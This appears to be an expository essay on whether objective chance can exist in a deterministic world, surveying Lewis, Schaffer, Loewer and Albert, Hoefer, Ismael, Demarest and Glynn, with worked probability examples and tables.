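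Lewis's statement comes in a postscript to the 1980 paper on the Principal Principle, reprinted in 1986. The philosopher Isaac Levi had asked how chance could be reconciled with determinism. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, answers that it can't be. A chance of heads that is already 0 or 1 cannot also be 50%, and if our world is deterministic it contains no chances "save chances of zero and one". The same goes for any deterministic enclave within an indeterministic world. (Lewis thought that ordinary coin tosses do have genuine chances, because air molecules behave in a chancy way, and so regarded the question as more urgent for determinists.)

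We can call a coin both chancy and deterministic without contradiction if we treat one of the descriptions as a useful fiction. For example, a scientist might pretend that coins are deterministic to simplify a calculation. Lewis compares this to Sherlock Holmes, who lived at 221B Baker Street in fiction, although nobody really lived there. But this doesn't help someone who thinks that the coin is really deterministic and also really has a 50% chance of heads.

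Loewer complains that neither Popper nor Lewis gives much of a reason to think that genuine chance requires indeterminism, and he offers one for them. If the laws are deterministic, they and the world's initial conditions together entail every fact. That leaves no further fact for a probability statement to describe, so it can only measure our ignorance. But the laws and initial conditions also entail a coin's weight, which is still a fact about the coin. Perhaps its chance of landing heads is another fact they entail. To rule this out, an incompatibilist has to say what a chance would have to be like.

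### The role of chance

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, does this by asking what role chance plays. Formally, a chance function takes a proposition, a time and a possible world (a complete way things could be) and returns a number between 0 and 1, in accordance with the rules of probability. Countless functions meet this description. Even the areas of regions on a tabletop obey the rules of probability, as Loewer notes, and nobody would think of betting by them. The chance function is the one whose values are connected in the right way to six other things:

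- credence, because knowing a chance should guide belief
- possibility, because whatever has some chance of happening can happen
- futurity, because chances concern what is still to come
- intrinsicness, because, roughly, exactly similar set-ups should have the same chances
- lawhood, because chances follow from laws of nature
- causation, because causes can alter the chances of their effects.

If a function breaks these connections by giving a determined event a value strictly between 0 and 1, its values are not chances, however useful they may be. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, rejects Schaffer's conclusion but regards this as the best-developed argument for it, and sets out each step. For an event such as a coin toss, Schaffer finds contradictions with the connections to credence, possibility and lawhood, but sees no problem with those to futurity, intrinsicness or causation.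 To derive the contradictions, suppose that a coin in a deterministic world has, at 11:59, a chance of one half of landing heads at noon.

### Credence given the whole past

The first contradiction uses a second version of the Principal Principle, which Lewis derived from the original. The original is C(A | XE) = x, where X is the proposition that the chance of A is x and E is admissible evidence. Let H be the complete history of the world up to the time in question, and let L be the world's laws, including any laws about how chances depend on history.

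1. History and laws are both admissible, so their conjunction is too. Putting HL in place of E gives C(A | XHL) = x.
2. H and L together already entail what the chance of A is. X therefore adds nothing to them, and we can drop it, which leaves C(A | HL) = x.
3. Since x is the chance of A, we can write

C(A | HL) = Ch(A).

According to the reformulated Principal Principle, an event's chance is the credence a reasonable person would have in it if their evidence were the whole history of the world so far and all its laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* compares chance to an expert whose opinion we should adopt, and the reformulated principle specifies what this expert knows.

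In a deterministic world, such an expert knows how the coin will land. Suppose it will land heads. Then H and L entail heads, so heads comes up in every possible world where both are true. Therefore C(heads | HL) = 1, and by the reformulated principle the chance of heads is 1. If the coin will land tails, H and L rule out heads, and the chance of heads is 0. Either result contradicts our supposition that the chance is one half.

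A bettor who accepts determinism and agrees with Schaffer can still be uncertain of the result. They know that the chance of heads is either 1 or 0, but not which. If they are equally confident of each, their credence in heads is one half, as it is for the coin under the cup.

Lewis's doubtful step is to treat the whole of H as admissible, however fine its detail. Handfield and Wilson trace his incompatibilism to this step. They argue that the original Principal Principle is neutral about determinism, and that what Lewis presents as a mere reformulation adds a substantial assumption about how much detail is admissible.

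The idea that admissible evidence bears on the outcome only by way of the chance doesn't settle the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists. Suppose someone is sure that the chance of heads is one half, then learns H and L and becomes certain of heads. A compatibilist can say that H and L are inadmissible because they bear on the outcome directly, like the report of a witness who saw the coin land. An incompatibilist can say that this person has discovered that the chance was 1 all along. We would need to know what the chance was before we could tell which of them is right. One point in the incompatibilist's favour is that a witness's report comes from after the toss, while H contains only the conditions that led up to it. We would normally examine those conditions to find out whether a toss was fair, though only in moderate detail.

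### Possibility and the laws

If a coin has some chance of landing tails, it can land tails. Schaffer makes this more exact with the Realization Principle. As Glynn states it, if the chance of a proposition at a time is greater than 0, the proposition is true in some possible world with the same laws as ours and the same history up to that time.

Suppose again that the deterministic coin will land heads, and that it has a one-half chance of landing tails. The Realization Principle then requires a world with the same laws and history where the coin lands tails instead. Determinism rules out such a world. The chance of tails must therefore be 0, and since the two chances add up to 1, the chance of heads is 1. If the coin will land tails, the chance of heads is 0 by the same reasoning.

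The Realization Principle holds fixed the exact history of the world, which people rarely do when they say that something can happen. A doctor who says that a patient could have caught a disease doesn't mean that the infection was compatible with the position of every molecule in the room. In *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, Emery argues that we can capture the connection between chance and possibility in a straightforward way without accepting incompatibilism. Emery also thinks that incompatibilism carries implausible metaphysical commitments that our best science doesn't require. So the principle is one way to make the ordinary link between chance and possibility precise, and someone who starts out undecided about deterministic chance has no obvious obligation to adopt it.

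The last contradiction concerns laws. According to Schaffer's Lawful Magnitude Principle, if the chance of a proposition at a time is x, then the history of the world up to that time and the laws together entail that it is x. So a chance of one half can't be a brute extra fact about one particular toss. The principle is plausible because otherwise two worlds with the same laws and the same past could differ in the chance of heads, and no observation made before the toss could reveal the difference. But Schaffer argues that the laws of a deterministic world do not yield chances. Newton's laws take the position and velocity of every part of the coin and give its later position and velocity, and no chance of one half appears in the calculation.

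Glynn presents the contradiction more strongly. History and the laws entail the result of the toss, so they entail that the chance of heads is 1 or that it is 0, which rules out one half. This version also needs the premise that whatever history and the laws entail has a chance of 1. Handfield and Wilson find that premise intuitive and note that it follows from the Principal Principle and Lewis's view of admissibility. But a compatibilist who has rejected Lewis's view of admissibility can reject the premise too. The simpler version, on which deterministic laws don't specify chances, avoids this reply, but its weakness is that the fundamental laws may not be the only laws. Glynn's example is Mendel's laws of inheritance, which give probabilities for the offspring of two pea plants whether or not the physics of the plants is deterministic. Schaffer replies that on Lewis's theory of laws such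 generalisations are not laws.

These three arguments are less independent than they first appear. Each contradiction comes from holding fixed the exact history of the world and its fundamental laws when working out what credence, possibilities or chances remain. Someone who thinks that a chance should hold fixed only a coarser description of the toss will revise all three principles in the same way, and can then keep a chance of one half without contradiction. The arguments do show that nobody can consistently accept both deterministic chances and Schaffer's three principles as they stand.

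Schaffer goes further and claims that in a deterministic world, the function that assigns only 1s and 0s plays the role of chance perfectly. It satisfies the principles above. In such a world, history and the laws entail every truth, so this function assigns 1 to whatever is true and 0 to whatever is false. Handfield and Wilson discuss a function of this kind, which they call the omniscient function, and observe that advising people to match their credences to it is useless in practice. The advice amounts to telling them to believe what is true. If guiding belief is part of the role of chance, it is at least questionable whether a quantity that nobody could use as a guide plays that role perfectly.

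### A chance attached to the beginning of the world

Chance may still have a place at the very beginning of the universe. Loewer describes a formulation of statistical mechanics by the philosopher David Albert that has three parts: Newton's deterministic laws, a statement that the universe began in a highly ordered condition, and a uniform probability distribution over the exact microstates it might have begun in. The probability of heads at noon is then the share of possible initial microstates that lead to heads at noon, which could well be one half. The laws and the initial microstate together determine everything that happens later, but the laws alone allow many initial microstates, and nothing earlier determined which one would occur.

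Schaffer treats such initial chances separately from the chances of later events and rejects them as well. The obvious difficulty is that, on Lewis's account of the fixed past, anything that has happened by a given moment has a chance of 1 at that moment. The world's initial state already exists at the first moment, so its chance is 1, and there was no earlier moment at which it could have had a lower chance. A similar problem arises for propensities, since there was no earlier situation with a tendency to produce the initial state.

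Even if we allowed an initial chance, it would be of no use to someone betting at a minute to noon. Lewis shows that if the reformulated Principal Principle is true, later chances come from earlier ones by taking account of everything that has happened in between:

Ch(A, later) = Ch(A, earlier | everything that happened in between).

This is why the chance of reaching the centre of Lewis's labyrinth fell after bad turns and rose after good ones. In a deterministic world, the complete history of any period, however short, settles everything that follows. An initial chance of 1/2 for heads would therefore change to 1 or 0 almost immediately and stay there until the bookmaker tossed the coin more than thirteen billion years later.

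A defender of initial chances can reply that these probabilities do not belong to any particular time. Handfield and Wilson think that the standard probability measure in statistical mechanics seems to be timeless in this way. This reply gives up the connection between chance and futurity, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight the connection deserves. Loewer does not include futurity in his list of what an account of scientific probability should achieve. His list includes guiding belief and explaining events. For deterministic theories, he also requires that a probability distribution over the initial conditions of the universe make sense and that probabilities other than 0 and 1 be compatible with determinism, so someone who starts from his list will not reach Schaffer's conclusion.

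### Substitutes for chance

Incompatibilists have to account for the gambler who believes in determinism and still says that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Handfield and Wilson argue that if incompatibilism is true, people in casinos are not entitled to say such things unless they have good reason to think that determinism is false, and hardly anyone has considered whether it is.

Schaffer's "epistemic chance" is, despite its name, a kind of epistemic probability. According to Glynn, Schaffer holds that the probabilities of statistical mechanics and similar sciences are merely epistemic if the world is deterministic. Take an ice cube in warm water. Newton's laws allow some arrangements of molecules that would make the ice grow and the water get warmer, but statistical mechanics gives these a tiny probability. Schaffer can accept that number as a guide to what we should expect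 when we know the temperature of the water and the size of the cube but not where each molecule is. Loewer objects that our ignorance can hardly have anything to do with why the ice melts. An incompatibilist can answer that the actual molecules and the laws make it melt, and that the probability only explains why we should have expected it to. This seems adequate for a single cube, though it doesn't yet explain why it should be a law that ice melts in warm water.

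Lewis developed a substitute in more detail, using an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. He divides all the possibilities into a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true. He then conditions a reasonable credence function on whichever member is in fact true. Jeffrey called the result objectified credence.

Suppose a bookmaker in a deterministic world has two coins, one balanced and one weighted, and tosses one of them. The partition has two members, "the coin is balanced" and "the coin is weighted". A reasonable person has a credence in heads of 0.5 given that the coin is balanced and 0.8 given that it is weighted. A bettor who thinks that either coin is equally likely has a credence of

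0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

If the bookmaker is tossing the weighted coin, the objectified credence in heads is 0.8, whatever the bettor thinks. The bettor can be ignorant of this number or wrong about it, and can discover it by examining the coin. In these respects it is like an unknown chance, even though the laws and the past have already fixed how the coin will land.

According to Lewis, genuine chance is itself a form of objectified credence. Each member of the relevant partition fully specifies the history of the world up to a certain time and how chances depend on history. Lewis pictures the partition as a grid of tiny squares, each black where the coin lands heads and white where it lands tails. If we blur our vision, a square that is half black looks mid-grey, and the shade of grey represents the chance of heads. Under determinism, history and the laws fix every outcome, so each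 square is entirely black or entirely white, and blurring produces no grey. To get intermediate values, the determinist has to use a coarser partition, with larger squares.

Lewis allows this, and calls the result "counterfeit chance". A suitable partition must meet three conditions. It must divide the possibilities naturally, without gerrymandering. It must be feasible, at least to some extent, to find out before the event which member is true. And it must not be feasible to find out anything that would divide the members further. The partition into balanced and weighted coins meets these conditions if the bettor can weigh and examine the coin but cannot measure the toss. After enough investigation, the bettor's credence settles at 0.8, and nothing more they could find out before the toss would change it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called such a credence resilient.

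A bettor with a high-speed camera and a fast computer could feasibly divide the possibilities more finely, which would change the counterfeit chance of heads. For this reason Lewis would not want to find counterfeit chances in fundamental physics, or even in a theory of radioactive decay, but thinks they will "serve the conversational needs of determinist gamblers". Lewis also notes that the dependence on a partition is harmless when all the reasonable candidates give the same answer. They very nearly do for a balanced coin tossed by hand.

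Counterfeit chances are also weak because they depend on credences that can differ between reasonable people. If the Principal Principle is true, any two reasonable people who knew the whole history of the world and the complete theory of chance would agree about the chance of heads. But if they knew only that the coin was weighted, one might have a credence of 0.8 in heads and the other 0.7. There would then be two counterfeit chances of heads, and only further evidence about how weighted coins behave could decide between them.

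### The premises that compatibilists deny

Those who think that chances summarise the world's history hold that the laws of a deterministic world can include probabilities, since the best summary of its history might contain some. Those who think that chance depends on the level of description deny that we have to hold fixed the exact microscopic history and the fundamental laws. The philosopher Gallow derives chances from the physics of coins and roulette wheels together with reasonable initial credences. Gallow defends a variant of the Principal Principle and so denies that a chance must match reasonable credence given the entire past.

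Part of this dispute may be about the word "chance". Gallow's deterministic chances and Lewis's counterfeit ones both depend on what it is reasonable to believe before learning the exact details of the toss, and for an ordinary coin both are about one half. Lewis would also agree with a compatibilist that the coin is certain to land heads given its exact condition and the laws. They disagree about which of these numbers should be called the chance. Handfield and Wilson suggest that the answer depends on the context. "Chance" would then work like "could", which people use more or less strictly depending on what they hold fixed. A physicist discussing determinism can truly say that the coin has no chance of landing tails, and a gambler can truly say an hour later that it has a 50% chance, because they are talking about different quantities. Lewis's remark that a chance of 0 or 1 cannot also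 be 50% would be true within either conversation, but would not show that either speaker is wrong.

Counterfeit and epistemic chances both depend on what it is reasonable to believe. Glynn claims that the laws of genetics and statistical mechanics supply probabilities that do not depend on anyone's beliefs, reasonable or not, even if the underlying physics is deterministic. Changing how we use the word "chance" would not settle whether this claim is true. If it is, Schaffer and Lewis have overlooked something in the world.

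## The view that chances summarise the world's history

David Lewis denied that a deterministic world could contain chances other than 0 and 1, but his own theory of chance seems to allow them. It says that chances are the probabilities in the best short summary of everything that ever happens. Loewer and the philosopher David Albert argue that the best summary of a deterministic world could well include probabilities. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, develops a version of this theory that starts from particular kinds of set-up, such as coin tosses and roulette spins.

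### The best-system account

According to Lewis's best-system account, the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from whichever true description of the world best balances simplicity and informativeness. A complete list of everything that ever happens would be as informative as possible but far too long to use. Newton's laws leave out most of the detail, but they take only a few lines and capture a great deal about how things move.

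A summary may include probabilities because they make some histories much easier to describe. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 503 heads, in no obvious order. Listing the results would take 1,000 entries, whereas "each toss independently has a chance of one half of landing heads" takes one line. Lewis judges such a summary partly by its fit, the probability it gives to what actually happened. A chance of 0.6 would make these exact results about 200 million times less probable than a chance of 0.5 does. A chance of 0.503 would make them about 2% more probable, but that gain is too small to justify a more complicated number. The best summary therefore uses one half, and that is the coin's chance, even though 50.3% of the tosses landed heads.

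On this account, two worlds that agree about every particular fact must also agree about their laws and chances. Philosophers call this thesis Humean supervenience, after David Hume. For a Humean, the tosses of a coin come first, and its chance of one half summarises them without influencing them. Many people find this the wrong way round, because they think laws govern what happens. Loewer regards the idea that laws govern as "a metaphysical vestige of the theological origins" of the concept of a law.

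Lewis thought that determinism leaves no room for such chances. Loewer suggests that this was because he was thinking only of laws that take the history up to a moment and give chances for what comes next. If those laws are deterministic, the chances they give are all 0 or 1. Hoefer considers another explanation, that deterministic laws may seem so informative already that adding probabilities could only make the summary longer. But Newton's laws imply almost nothing about what actually happens until we add a starting state. They don't even imply that there are any planets. Adding the exact starting state of every particle would make the summary complete but far too long. A probability distribution over the possible starting states takes only a line, and it may add a great deal of information.

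### Statistical mechanics as the best system

In *Physics and Chance*, Albert imagines a rock moving steadily through otherwise empty space, in a world that obeys Newton's laws exactly. We would expect the rock to carry on as it is, but Newton's laws also allow its particles to be moving in a way that makes it suddenly fly apart. Very few arrangements of the particles would do this, so statistical mechanics gives it a very low probability.

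To do so, physicists describe the microstate of a system of N particles with 6N numbers, three for the position of each particle and three for its momentum. Each possible microstate is then a point in a space of 6N dimensions, and a macrostate such as "a glass of warm water with an ice cube in it" is a region of that space. The entropy of a macrostate depends on the region's volume V:

S = k log V,

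where k is a constant. Suppose that a partition confines a gas of 100 molecules to the left half of a box. Removing the partition doubles the room available to each molecule, and so multiplies V by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If we treat equal volumes as equally probable, the probability of later finding all 100 molecules back in the left half is about one in 10³⁰.

Albert and Loewer add two assumptions to Newton's deterministic laws. As Chen (2020) states them in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, the first is that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy, which Albert calls the Past Hypothesis. The second is that the probability distribution over the microstates in that macrostate is uniform, so that equal volumes have equal probabilities.

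The Past Hypothesis is needed because Newton's laws work equally well backwards. Suppose an ice cube in a glass is half melted. Nearly all the microstates that fit its present macrostate lead to more melting. But nearly all of them also developed from a state in which the ice was more melted ten minutes ago and then refroze by itself. A uniform distribution over the present macrostate would therefore give good predictions about the future but absurd conclusions about the past. The Past Hypothesis excludes microstates that could not have developed from a low-entropy beginning, including almost all of those with absurd pasts.

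The chance of an outcome A, given a present macrostate M, is then a ratio of volumes:

Ch(A | M) = V(microstates in M that lead to A) ÷ V(microstates in M),

counting only those with the right kind of past. Volumes do not change as microstates develop in accordance with Newton's laws, so we would get the same answer by measuring the corresponding regions at the beginning of the universe. For melting ice, the ratio is extremely close to 1.

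Suppose we divide the initial macrostate into a million parts of equal volume, and 2,000 of these lead to a world in which, at a minute to noon, a bookmaker is about to toss an ordinary coin. If 1,000 of those 2,000 lead to heads, the chance of heads is one half. If we add to the macrostate that the coin has an off-centre weight, perhaps only 500 parts remain and 400 of those lead to heads, so the chance is 0.8. Each part leads to just one result, but many parts are compatible with the macrostate at a minute to noon.

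Nobody can calculate these volumes for a real coin. We can expect a ratio near one half because very small changes in a toss switch the result, so the microstates that lead to heads are closely mixed with those that lead to tails.

### Why an initial distribution might be a law

Loewer thinks this package is a plausible candidate for the best system of a classical world, because it is short yet approximately entails the laws of thermodynamics. It would also explain why it is a law that ice melts in warm water. Newton's laws cannot make this a law by themselves, since they also allow the reverse process. If the uniform distribution belongs to the best system, it is itself a law, so what follows from it can be a law too.

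Loewer contrasts this with Jaynes's approach, which derives a uniform distribution from our lack of information. If entropy fell throughout a world's history, lukewarm water would regularly separate into ice and hot water. Someone who relied only on lack of information would still call this overwhelmingly improbable, however often it happened. In the best-system account, the probabilities have to fit what happens, so people in that world would need a different distribution.

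In a later work, *The Mentaculus Vision*, Loewer treats the package as the source of probabilities for every science. The name "Mentaculus" comes from a Coen Brothers film, and an interview with Loewer on Preposterous Universe describes the idea as a "probability map of the universe". Given any macroscopic description of the world, the package should provide a probability for any other, whether it concerns ice, coins or elections. Chen quotes Loewer as saying that the Past Hypothesis "looks, walks and talks" like a fundamental law, and argues that even people who think laws govern events should accept it as one.

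This is an ambitious claim for three assumptions, and Chen lists critics who doubt that the early universe had a well-defined entropy, or that its initial state can explain how small parts of it behave today. Macrostates also have vague boundaries. For example, there is no exact temperature at which water becomes "warm". This vagueness should make little difference to a coin's chance of landing heads, because moving a boundary slightly would add or remove about as many states that lead to heads as states that lead to tails. Loewer also admits that a pattern found throughout the universe seems to need an explanation, and that no earlier event can explain the initial distribution.

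### Hoefer's chances from kinds of set-up

Hoefer accepts that chances summarise history but wants to separate them from the laws of physics. If chances exist only where the best system of laws includes them, nobody can be sure any exist, because nobody knows what that system is. Hoefer finds this unacceptable, since lotteries and card games plainly involve objective probabilities. Hoefer instead proposes a best system of chances alone, made up of regularities such as "whenever set-up S occurs, outcome A has chance x". These can describe diseases and trains as well as particles.

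In the set-up for a coin toss, a roughly uniform disc rises and falls at least a foot and turns over many times. It lands on a flat surface or in the hand of someone who is not trying to control the result, and the force of the toss varies irregularly between tosses. A small child's flip that turns the coin over once does not count. About half the tosses that count land heads, in an irregular order and with much the same frequency in different times and places. For Hoefer, this pattern makes the chance of heads one half, whether or not physics is deterministic.

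A frequency without this stability is not a chance. Hoefer's example is the 09:37 train. If its delays are irregular and their distribution stays much the same over the years, there is a chance that it will be late tomorrow. If it is nearly always late on Fridays and on time on Mondays, and even this pattern keeps changing, there is still a frequency of late trains, but it probably isn't a chance.

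Hoefer also allows chances where there are few or no results to count. Perhaps nobody has ever built a roulette wheel with 43 slots, but if somebody did, each slot would have a chance of 1/43. The symmetry of the wheel and the behaviour of other wheels support this number. If somebody tossed a coin once and then melted it down, its chance of landing heads was still one half, because the toss was one of a great many of the same kind.

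Frigg and Hoefer apply this theory to statistical mechanics and conclude that its probabilities are objective chances, even though the underlying physics is deterministic. Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, goes further and argues that claims about chance are clearer when they have a deterministic basis, because we can then say what they are about, whereas people who believe in primitive chances struggle to say what they mean by chance.

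Hoefer and Loewer could disagree about the numerical chance of an event. Suppose the best summary of how particles behave implies that the 09:37 train has about a 30% chance of being late on a typical morning, but throughout history it is late on only 15% of mornings. Hoefer would bet using 15%. A summary can fit an enormous number of particle events very well without fitting a few thousand trains, and only someone who thinks the particle chances produce the trains' arrivals would insist on 30%. Loewer's package has a single probability distribution for everything, so its defenders would have to use 30% or change the package. Nobody has found such a case or could do the calculation that would reveal one.

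This flexibility makes Hoefer's chances less objective. On his account, the best system of chances is the one that best suits creatures like us, who have limited knowledge and need probabilities we can discover and use. Emery defines objective chances as independent of what kind of creature we are. Hoefer's chances don't meet that definition, although the frequencies they are based on are as objective as anything else.

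### Whether it pays to follow such chances

Lewis challenged people who believe in chances over and above the pattern of events to show why knowing a chance should affect what we believe. The pattern itself seems better able to explain why it should, and Hoefer tries to prove that it is.

If the chance of heads is one half in Hoefer's sense, then about half of all tosses land heads, and the heads are spread fairly evenly through history. So in most runs of, say, 100 tosses, the proportion of heads is near one half. Someone who must use one credence for every toss will be closer to the truth in most runs with 0.5 than with any substantially different number.

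Suppose that people can buy or sell, for 55p, a ticket that pays £1 if a coin lands heads. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads will buy, and someone with a credence of 0.5 will sell. If they trade one ticket on each of 100 tosses and 50 land heads, the buyer pays £55 and gets back £50. The buyer profits only if there are more than 55 heads, which happens in about 14% of the 100-toss runs in a long record that resembles a fair coin's.

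Hoefer is careful to say that following the chances works *most* of the time, not that it will *probably* work. If "probably" referred to another chance, we would need a reason to be guided by that chance too, and the argument would be circular.

A bettor may want to know about only one toss. Hoefer answers that having a credence of 0.5 throughout 100 tosses means having it on each of them, and that a reasonable policy cannot consist of unreasonable parts. This argument needs a further assumption. To get from "most tosses" to "this toss", the bettor must have no reason to think that this one is special, and must treat it like the others. *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer, 2004) likewise says that a similar argument from frequencies relies on a principle of indifference. The assumption seems harmless if the bettor knows nothing else about the toss, but it is an assumption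 about reasonable belief and does not follow from the pattern of outcomes.

The argument is also weaker for rare set-ups. Hoefer imagines that people spin the 43-slot wheel only 800 times in all of history, and that double zero comes up 32 times, or once in 25 spins. If 12 of the 32 came in the last 90 spins, someone betting on a run of 50 spins would usually have done better with 1/43 than with 1/25. If the results had been spread more evenly, 1/25 would have been the better guide. Hoefer concedes that following the chance isn't guaranteed to pay in such cases.

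### Someone who knows the exact microstate

Incompatibilists object that someone who knew the exact microstate and the laws would be certain how the coin would land, so the chance was never one half.

Loewer deals with this through ordinary conditional probability. By the Principal Principle, someone who accepts the package should begin with a uniform distribution of credence over the possible initial microstates. As Loewer explains, learning macroscopic facts then rules out some microstates and leaves the distribution uniform over the rest. In the example with a million parts, someone who knows only the macrostate at a minute to noon is left with 2,000 parts and a credence in heads of one half. If they could learn the actual microstate, their credence would become 1 or 0. Both credences come from the same initial distribution, so they do not conflict.

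Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, has its own initial probability distribution over the positions of particles. Loewer points out that once someone adopts this distribution as their credences, the laws limit how much they can ever learn about those positions. A bettor could therefore never learn enough to improve on the chances of Bohmian mechanics, although they could learn enough to improve on the chances of a coin toss.

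Hoefer keeps Lewis's explanation of admissible evidence but drops the rule that history is always admissible. Under determinism, the complete history and the laws directly entail the result, so Hoefer treats them like a reliable crystal ball. Both give better guidance than the chance does, without showing that the chance was wrong.

Partial information can also change which chance someone should use. Suppose your own flips, when they start heads up, tend to turn the coin over an even number of times and so land heads more often than not. Someone who knows this should use the higher probability of heads, while someone who knows only that you are flipping a coin should use one half. Hoefer regards both as objective chances, attached to different set-ups. On his view, a chance is "a guide to life when you can't find a better one", and the exact microstate would be the best guide.

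These chances do not change with time as Lewis's do. Hoefer says that if yesterday's toss had a chance of one half of landing heads, it still has that chance today, even for people who now have better evidence because they have seen the result. So the coin under the cup has a chance of one half of showing heads, and a bettor who has not looked can use that chance directly, instead of dividing their credence between chances of 1 and 0 as they would on Lewis's view.

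Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, thinks that Lewis's followers should be glad to give up this dependence on time. Casinos, statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory all seem to involve deterministic chances, and denying them would be awkward for Lewis's philosophy. Briggs argues that such chances can still guide credence and follow from the laws, though they do not exactly satisfy principles that treat chances as belonging to particular times, including some that Schaffer uses against them. Someone who accepted those principles because they fit Lewis's general picture of laws and chance has good reason to revise them rather than reject deterministic chances, since that picture does not need the principles. But that is no reason for someone who thinks a chance must concern an open future to revise them.

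### Undermining

The dependence of chances on history creates a problem that Lewis called undermining. Consider a world whose entire history consists of four coin tosses, two of which land heads. To keep things simple, suppose that chance equals frequency, so the chance of heads on each toss is one half. The chance of four heads in a row is then

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

But if all four tosses had landed heads, the frequency of heads would have been 1, and so would the chance. Four heads is therefore incompatible with the hypothesis that the chance is one half. Given this hypothesis, the credence in four heads should be 1/16 according to the Principal Principle, but it must be 0 according to the rules of probability.

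Best systems allow chances to differ from exact frequencies, but they have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that has a chance of one half and has been tossed only a modest number of times. There is a tiny but nonzero chance that the next million tosses all land heads, which would outweigh the earlier results and change the coin's chance. Albert and Loewer's package likewise gives a minute probability to initial microstates that would produce a history with a different best system. The discrepancy is too small for a bettor to notice, but it is still a contradiction. Most of those who have examined Lewis's argument accept it, although Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that Humean supervenience and the Principal Principle may be compatible.

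Lewis could not solve the problem by calling the hypothesis about chance inadmissible, since the Principal Principle would then never apply to anything. In 1994, following proposals by Ned Hall and Michael Thau, Lewis accepted a repaired principle:

C(A | HT) = Ch(A | T).

H is the history so far and T is the true theory of chance. Instead of matching the chance of A, our credence should match the chance of A given that T is true. In the four-toss world, T is true exactly when two tosses land heads. Six of the sixteen possible sequences meet this condition, and only one of those six begins with two heads. Before the first toss, the two principles therefore give these results:

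| Outcome | Original principle | Repaired principle |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on the first two tosses | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Four heads | 1/16 | 0 |

The repaired principle removes the contradiction, but it treats the tosses as if they affected one another, since a head on the first toss makes a head on the second less likely. This effect is very small in a longer history. If a world contained a million tosses and exactly half landed heads, the credence in heads on the first two would be 0.24999975 instead of 0.25. Lewis still thought the original principle captured our concept of chance, and concluded that nothing in a Humean world fits that concept perfectly, though something comes very close.

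Hoefer prefers to keep the original principle but restrict its use. The argument that people do well by following chances applies to runs of events that are short compared with the whole of history, so it doesn't support using a chance to predict all of history at once.

Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, thinks the repair was a mistake. A person can use a theory of chance to form expectations without taking the theory's truth as evidence. Nor could they be certain that it is true, because on the Humean view its truth depends partly on the future. They should divide their confidence among the possible theories and average the chances, as Lewis's bettor did to reach a credence of 62% in heads. Since nobody is certain of a single theory, the contradiction never arises.

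This describes how people really use chances, but it does not work in the four-toss world if they know that there will be only four tosses. The chance of heads must then be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Suppose someone is 20% confident of each. Since the chance is 1 exactly when all four tosses land heads, they should also be 20% confident of four heads. But averaging the chances gives

0.2 × (0 + 1/256 + 1/16 + 81/256 + 1) ≈ 28%,

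because the theories with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 also give four heads some probability. Ismael's defence would be that a theory of chance gives probabilities for any finite series of events, but usually none for the claim that nothing else will ever happen. As long as there may be more tosses to come, four heads do not establish that the chance is 1. Averaging is therefore safe for people who don't know when history will end, which includes everyone who has ever placed a bet.

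Ismael's later *The Tension in Humeanism* argues more generally that laws and chances are supposed to guide people who know only part of the world's history, but on the Humean view they depend on all of it. Anyone who knew enough to be certain of the chances would therefore no longer need their guidance.

### A real chance at the beginning

The philosopher Heather Demarest keeps the uniform distribution but denies that it is only a summary. On Demarest's view, the selection of the universe's initial microstate was a real chance event, the only one that a deterministic world needs. Everything afterwards followed from it. The probability of one half for a coin toss comes from that initial chance together with what we know about the macrostate at the time of the toss.

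The ratios of volumes are the same as in Albert and Loewer's package, so a bettor would accept the same bets. But nothing that happens later could change the initial chances, so there is no undermining. An improbable initial microstate would have produced a history in which lukewarm water kept separating into ice and hot water. The uniform distribution would still have been correct in that case, whereas for a Humean the chances would have been different.

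Schaffer's objection that the initial state was never in the future applies directly to this proposal. Demarest also faces Lewis's challenge to explain why such a chance should guide belief. Ned Hall has answered this challenge for primitive chances in general by saying that it is part of the concept of chance that knowing one constrains reasonable credence. Hoefer objects that Hall only asserts this. The initial event also happened just once, so nobody can check its chances by repeating it. The evidence for a uniform distribution is that ice melts, gases spread and coins land heads about half the time, and Loewer takes the distribution to summarise these same facts.

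## The view that chance depends on the level of description

A breeder can predict the offspring of two pea plants without knowing how the universe began or whether the plants' particles obey deterministic laws. Most sciences that use probabilities can also do without this knowledge. Glynn argues that their probabilities are chances even in a deterministic world, as long as we say which level of description each one belongs to. On this view, the same outcome can have one chance at the level of genes and another at the level of particles.

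### Two chances for one pea plant

A pea plant carries two copies of the gene for pea shape and two of the gene for pea colour. Round is dominant over wrinkled, and yellow over green. Suppose a breeder crosses two plants that each have one copy of each version of both genes. By Mendel's laws, an offspring has a 1/2 chance of getting two matching copies for shape and an independent 1/2 chance of getting two matching copies for colour, so its chance of matching in both is 1/4. Its chance of having round green peas is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. Mendel's experiments, on about 29,000 plants, gave ratios close to these.

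If the world is Newtonian and the exact state of every particle at the moment of crossing guarantees round green peas, the fundamental laws give this outcome a chance of 1, while Mendel's laws give it a chance of 0.1875. Lewis thought that one event could not have two chances, but he allowed the chance of reaching the centre of the labyrinth to be 42% at 11:00 and 26% at 11:30, which is no contradiction because the times differ. Glynn treats levels as Lewis treats times. The chance of round green peas is 0.1875 at the genetic level and 1 at the microphysical level, and each of Schaffer's three principles must specify a level.

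| Chance and | Schaffer's principle | Glynn's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | History and the laws entail the chance | History and the laws of a level entail the chance at that level |
| Credence | The chance equals reasonable credence given history and all the laws | The chance at a level equals reasonable credence given history and the laws of that level |
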